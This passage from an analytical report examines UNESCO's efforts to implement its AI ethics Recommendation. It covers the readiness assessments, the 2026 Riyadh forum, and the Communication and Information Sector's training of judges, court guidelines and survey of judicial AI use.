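These numbers don't measure changes in the law. Counting those changes would require matching new laws to the roadmaps and judging whether the government would have passed them anyway. Chile is the best case so far, with instructions to agencies, a revised policy and a bill within about a year of the assessment. Its example suggests that an assessment can contribute to policy when a government already wants to act. How often that happens in 70 countries is unknown.

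### Obstacles and criticism

UNESCO's 2025 submission also lists what stood in countries' way. The UN commission had asked about AI in science and innovation, so the answers lean towards research:

- **Legal:** unclear rules on sharing and managing data held back AI policy in several countries, Chile among them.
- **Social and cultural:** in Senegal, farming and environmental tools trained only on data from French-speaking cities did not work well in rural areas or in local languages. Women made up fewer than 30% of science and technology students.
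- **Scientific and educational:** only 15% of South Africans had basic computer skills, against a global average of about 44%.
- **Economic:** Indonesia spent 0.2% of its GDP on research and development, and needed nine million more technology workers by 2030.
- **Technological:** 17% of people in rural Kenya had an internet connection, compared with 44% in the cities, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.

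A parliament could fix the first of these problems with a good law, while the rest need money, teachers and cables for many years. Jelassi's "toolbox" can help a government identify such problems, but it doesn't provide the money to fix them.

Senegal's experience also points to a gap in the questionnaire. The team reports whether there is data to train AI systems in the country's languages, but not how well the systems people already use work in them. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on this subject in November 2026. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, AI performs substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and people can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A good extra question would be whether a country tests AI systems with the help of native speakers, as the panel suggests, although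 the panel was not evaluating UNESCO's tool.

UNESCO anticipated some objections to its methodology. It accepts that a team may not be able to answer every question, and lets the team use local data where international databases have none. UNESCO is also comparing the completed assessments to improve the method, and says that the reports received "global peer review" at its own forum on AI ethics in 2025. But UNESCO is still reviewing its own tool, partly with money from a foundation that funds the assessments. A stronger test would be for outsiders to return to a country after a few years and check each item in its roadmap.

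The UN's Joint Inspection Unit has examined UNESCO from outside, though not this tool in particular. Goitsemang (2026), in *Review of management and administration*, found that UNESCO has no central system for tracking decisions, and that this weakens accountability. This gap will probably also make it hard for UNESCO to track what 70 governments do with their roadmaps.

### What the Riyadh forum decided

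Implementation was the main subject of UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics, in Riyadh in September 2026. The Saudi news site Ajel reported that the agenda included states' progress since 2021, the institutional, financial and technical obstacles, funding for AI governance, and the readiness assessment. Regnér, UNESCO's deputy head, said at the opening that the forum would explore how to turn ethical principles into practice, according to Xinhua. Jelassi, who had left by then, had been making the same point for three years.

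The main result was a joint statement from Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, an AI ethics research centre in Riyadh, after a closed meeting of ministers on 15 September. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026), Regnér co-chaired the meeting with Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads both the Saudi AI authority and ICAIRE's board.

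The fullest account is allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), which relies on the host country's official news agency. The participants wanted countries to keep using the Recommendation as their common framework. They called on UNESCO to give member states more support with national strategies that build on its tools and suit each country's capacities, culture and languages. They also asked for particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, and for more equal access to AI skills and infrastructure.

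These requests match the obstacles UNESCO listed the year before. But the passages allAfrica quotes contain no sum of money, deadline or target number of countries. The ministers could not have committed UNESCO's budget in any case, because only the General Conference can approve it.

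## What does Jelassi's own sector do to put the Recommendation into practice?

Under Jelassi, the Communication and Information Sector helped apply the Recommendation mainly by training judges, prosecutors and public servants on AI. It did this alongside its older work on media, online platforms and access to information.

### How the two sectors divide the work

In May 2024, Jelassi's sector held a session on AI in the courts at the UN's forum on the information society. The moderator, Prateek Sibal, coordinates the sector's work on AI, which ITU's programme describes as focused on "the judiciary and policymakers". ITU's *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a session at the 2023 forum on the text and its two assessment tools, run by UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector. UNESCO's flyer on the Recommendation also directs readers to that sector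 and gives Gabriela Ramos's email address.

A European Commission project to help states implement the Recommendation paid for the sector's toolkit and guidelines for courts, according to UNESCO (2024). So it is fair to count the sector's work with judges as implementation, although Jelassi did not mention the Recommendation in his opening remarks at the May 2024 session.

The heads of the two sectors also appeared together in August 2021, a month after Jelassi took office, when he led a delegation that included Ramos to a meeting of the G20's digital ministers in Trieste. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Dialogues with G20 Digital Ministers on Digital Cooperation for Better Future* reports that Ramos presented the draft Recommendation, while Jelassi talked about practical help. He said UNESCO had just finished asking 32 African countries what they needed for AI and would soon offer training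 to judges and tools to young people and policymakers. He also promoted his sector's Internet Universality Indicators, which countries can use to assess their digital environment, much as they can use the readiness assessment for AI.

On the 2026 panel in India, the moderator, Squicciarini of the Social and Human Sciences Sector, asked Jelassi about the role of information in raising awareness because of the sector he led. At both events, the two sectors shared a platform and divided the topics. The European project is better evidence than these events that they worked towards the same goal.

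### Communication and information in the text

Paragraphs 112 to 115 of UNESCO's text cover the policy area of communication and information. Under paragraph 112, states should use AI to improve access to information, for example by publishing more official data. They should also teach people enough about digital media to resist disinformation and understand recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show each user (paragraph 114). Journalists should have the rights and resources to report on AI's benefits and harms, and should use AI ethically themselves (paragraph 115).

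Paragraph 113 is the most demanding. States should make sure that the companies and others who build and run AI systems respect free expression when software produces, removes or ranks content. When online services remove something, they should promptly tell users why and let them appeal, and users should have access to a range of viewpoints. The paragraph mentions regulation as a way to achieve this.

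UNESCO's guidelines for the governance of digital platforms, published in November 2023, deal with the same problems. Platforms use AI to rank posts and find ones to remove, so any rule on transparency or appeals is partly a rule about AI. In Digital Watch's transcript of his May 2024 remarks, Jelassi presents the guidelines as a response to disinformation and hate speech, in a year with more than 80 elections, and doesn't make the connection to AI. The guidelines are relevant to implementing paragraph 113, but he gives no evidence that any platform or government had changed its practice because of them.

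Training judges falls under a different policy area, governance. Under paragraph 63, states should strengthen the judiciary's capacity to decide cases about AI. They should also put safeguards in place, including human oversight and judicial independence, for when courts use AI themselves. Deciding cases about AI and using it require separate skills, and a judge who doesn't use AI may still have to rule on a police force's use of facial recognition.

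### The case for training judges

Jelassi's 2023 article is about the first of those skills. It argues for using existing law, as Sibal did at the 2024 session, and draws on constitutional safeguards and data protection law as well as human rights. Jelassi added that a single judgment can set a precedent and let a country "leap forward" in that area of law. He wanted courts to help people such as those wrongly identified by police facial recognition, or artists who believe an AI developer has stolen their work.

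This is a good argument for the person the police misidentified, but a weaker one for the artist, who would mostly depend on copyright law. It also depends on other judges following a precedent, which only some legal systems require. And a court can act only after somebody has found out about the system and brought a case.

Jelassi supported the argument with three cases, then gave two examples of government systems that had gone wrong. They differ in who made the decision and in whether the system was AI.

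| Example | Who acted | Was it AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Billboards in São Paulo's metro | A Brazilian court | Yes: software estimated riders' emotion, age and gender |
| Italian food delivery app | The data protection authority, not a court | Automated management of couriers, which may or may not count as AI |
| Arrest of a peaceful protester | European Court of Human Rights | Yes: facial recognition |
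| Australia's Robodebt | Jelassi cites no ruling, but a court declared a debt unlawful in 2019 | No: a fixed formula |
| Dutch fraud system | Jelassi cites no ruling | Partly: a self-learning model helped select people for checks |

The Brazilian case supports him best. A consumer association sued the metro operator in 2018, before the country's data protection act took effect, and won in 2021. The court ordered the company to pay damages for harm to the public. Jelassi loosely calls these damages a fine.

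In *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023), the European Court ruled on the case of a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. It found that Russia had violated his right to privacy by using facial recognition to identify and locate him, and his freedom of expression by arresting and convicting him. It did not ban facial recognition in general. The judgment came almost four years after his arrest, when Russia had already left the European human rights system, so it was more useful to judges elsewhere than to Glukhin. Protection through the courts can therefore come much later than the "right now" of Jelassi's article.

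The Italian authority's fine shows that existing data protection law can apply to an algorithm, but it is poor evidence about judges. Jelassi could have cited a court ruling from the same industry. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system for ranking couriers discriminated against those who missed work for protected reasons, such as a strike.

He used the last two examples to argue for training public servants, but both are more complicated than he suggests. Robodebt spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year and compared the result with what they had reported every two weeks. It then demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. These false debts were its main harm, although Jelassi writes that it "wrongly denied welfare support". Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the method would be unlawful without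 a change in legislation, so a course on AI would probably not have helped them.

The Dutch scandal involved childcare benefits paid by the tax authority, not tax fraud. It also shows the risk of relying on courts. For years, until 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule that made parents repay their full benefits over small errors. But in February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to privacy. Jelassi left out that ruling, which would have been one of the strongest examples for his argument.

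### What the sector teaches

UNESCO opened its first online course on AI and the rule of law in 2022. It developed the course with The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, and with support from the National Judicial College and others, according to IAU's *Unesco MOOC Artificial Intelligence and The Rule of Law*. The six modules cover:

- why digital technology matters for justice systems;
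- how courts use AI;
- online courts;
- algorithmic bias in judicial decisions;
- human rights;
- AI ethics and governance.

According to UNESCO's leaflet, the course does not consider AI's effect on substantive law or whether legal doctrine needs to change. This gap is surprising given Jelassi's argument, since a judge who applies old law to a new system has to answer such questions. The course does include cases in which AI affected human rights, but four of its six modules are mainly about what happens inside the justice system.

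UNESCO's *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary* (2023) comes closer to what Jelassi wanted. It is a 212-page teaching guide for judges, prosecutors, lawyers and the institutions that train them, and it explains the relevant human rights law and the first court decisions on AI. Nine in ten of the 32 African countries in UNESCO's needs survey had asked for this kind of help for their judiciaries.

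In his article, Jelassi cites a 2022 framework that sets out the skills public servants need to govern digital technology. It covers planning digital projects, using and governing data, and managing digital work. Jelassi called it "definitive", a strong claim for a document that was a year old. He said how many judges had been trained but not how many public servants.

The guidelines for courts took longer. UNESCO published a draft in August 2024 and received comments from 92 people and organisations in 41 countries (IGF's *Award Event 109 Guidelines for the use of AI Systems*, 2024). The final version, from December 2025, has 15 principles and gives separate advice to court administrations and to individual judges (Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*). It covers everything from buying a system to evaluating it, and countries can use it as a starting point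 for their own rules (CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*). Later that month, Jelassi discussed the guidelines at a roundtable with the UN's expert on judicial independence and a former American federal judge (fundsforNGOs' *Algorithmic Justice and Human Rights*, 2025).

A second online course followed in 2026, around the time Jelassi left. Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI* names the university's business and government schools as the other partners. The course is free and has EU funding. Pingen (2026), in *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*, lists legal research, analysis of evidence, translation and sentencing assessments among the course's topics. The course also has a module on women's rights, the first in a UNESCO course on AI for judges. The emphasis is still on AI that courts use.

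### How many people learned about AI?

In May 2024 Jelassi said that UNESCO had trained 36,000 judges and prosecutors in 160 countries, but this training was on freedom of expression and the safety of journalists, and had been running for 11 or 12 years. He gave a separate figure of "close to 6,000" for the online course on AI.

The smaller figure agrees with the other accounts. Jelassi's 2023 article gives a figure of over 5,400 people from more than 140 countries, and European Training Platform's *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* gives over 5,900 from 142. These figures count people the course "reached", who may not all have finished it.

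In Trieste, Jelassi spoke of offering AI training to 23,000 judicial operators, UNESCO's term for judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff. UNESCO had already trained that many on free expression and related subjects, as he said when the course opened (IndiaAI). The course reached about a quarter of that number, fewer than UNESCO had hoped.

Later texts blur the difference between the general judges' programme and the AI programme. UNESCO's *2nd High-level Meeting of Women Judicial Leaders of Africa* (2026), a set of talking points, combines the two and claims "tens of thousands" of judicial operators in over 160 countries. A listener would probably assume they had all studied AI.

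In May 2024, Jelassi described training judges as part of creating good conditions for journalists. Journalists also deal with police officers and members of parliament, he said, so UNESCO had started training those groups too. AI was a recent addition to the training. The sector therefore had contacts in courts around the world before it had anything to teach about AI, which is a good practical reason for it to do this work rather than the sector that leads on the Recommendation.

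### The survey of judges and lawyers

The May 2024 session launched the results of a survey of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff about their use of AI, especially chatbots. More than 500 people from 96 countries responded between September and December 2023. Juan David Gutiérrez, a Colombian professor who helped design the survey, presented it. Digital Watch's title calls the session a launch of the guidelines, but they were still in preparation.

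UNESCO (2024) found that 93% of respondents were familiar with AI and 44% had used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. "Familiar" is a somewhat strong word, because most respondents placed themselves in the middle of the scale and very few called themselves experts.

Gutiérrez added that some 71% of the people who used AI tools had used a free version, 12% paid for their own subscription, and only 16% had access through their employer. Most used chatbots to search for laws and earlier judgments, while others used them to summarise or improve a text, write emails or collect ideas. Searching is risky because chatbots can invent cases, and Sibal mentioned American lawyers who had cited fictitious ones in court. Free accounts also raise the question of what happens to confidential case files, and respondents named privacy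 and security among their worries.

About nine in ten thought UNESCO should issue guidelines, and a large majority wanted mandatory rules. The first result is weaker than it looks because UNESCO was asking about its own plans.

The survey has other limits. It averages about five people per country, too few to describe any one country's judiciary, and it mixes judges with lawyers, whose duties are quite different. People who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues are. The answers are three years old, and many more people use chatbots now. The survey was still useful in 2024 because it showed that some people in the justice system were using these tools before their institutions had made any rules.

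### What has the training changed?

There is little evidence beyond attendance, and the best of it concerns rules that courts have adopted. Paraguay's Supreme Court worked with UNESCO on a regulation that allows AI only to support human decisions and requires disclosure when it influences a case, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. Colombia's judicial council also wrote guidelines on generative AI with UNESCO, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* records. These are real results, but they came from direct help to institutions rather than from courses. They also govern how courts use AI, so they don't show judges protecting anyone from a company's or a government's system, as Jelassi had argued they could.

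Accounts of the training contain little about its effects. UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three days of training in Bangkok for 27 judges from 13 countries. It reports what the speakers and judges thought, but no test of what the judges learned and no later check on their work. The three cases in Jelassi's article don't show the training's effects either, because he doesn't claim that the judges or officials involved had taken a UNESCO course.

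UNESCO could find out more without much expense by testing participants before the course and some months after, looking for judgments that use the toolkit's reasoning, or repeating the 2023 survey to see whether the 9% has risen. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of a UNESCO course from that of everything else judges have heard about AI since 2023.

### The village radio

On the 2026 panel, Jelassi argued for training policymakers too, as a counterweight to companies that put profit first. This is plausible, but a well-informed government can still decide to favour the companies.

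Just before this, he told the audience about his most memorable day in five years at UNESCO, a visit the previous week to a village in southern Africa. Fifteen small communities had lived without radio, television, mobile phones or the internet. UNESCO set up a community radio station and a transmission tower. Phone companies then added equipment to the tower, which brought mobile service and later internet access. UNESCO also installed a system to warn people of floods, which had been killing their cattle.

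The village was almost certainly Garahwa, in eastern Zimbabwe near the border with Mozambique. Matambo's *Government reaffirms commitment to expanding community radio network* quotes Jelassi and reports that officials and UNESCO representatives delivered radio equipment there and to Tongogara that week. The main facts of Jelassi's story hold up, but Chigeza's *The tower that has connected a forgotten people in Chipinge* reports that a Zimbabwean company, Transmedia, led the tower project with support from UNESCO and the UN Development Programme. It also reports that villagers could make urgent calls before the tower was built, though only through Mozambican networks.

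None of the equipment in Jelassi's story depends on AI, and he said only that AI "can contribute" to changing lives in this way. The story is good evidence for the value of his sector's traditional work on access to information. It is also a reminder that people without a phone signal won't get much from an AI service. It is weak evidence for the value of training policymakers, because life in the village changed mostly through a tower, solar panels and a transmitter. The training there taught volunteers to make radio programmes.

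In the same week, Jelassi met Zimbabwe's minister for information and communication technology to discuss national frameworks for AI and digital work in the public sector, according to Onyeagoro (2026). That meeting was much closer to his argument, but he did not mention it on the panel.
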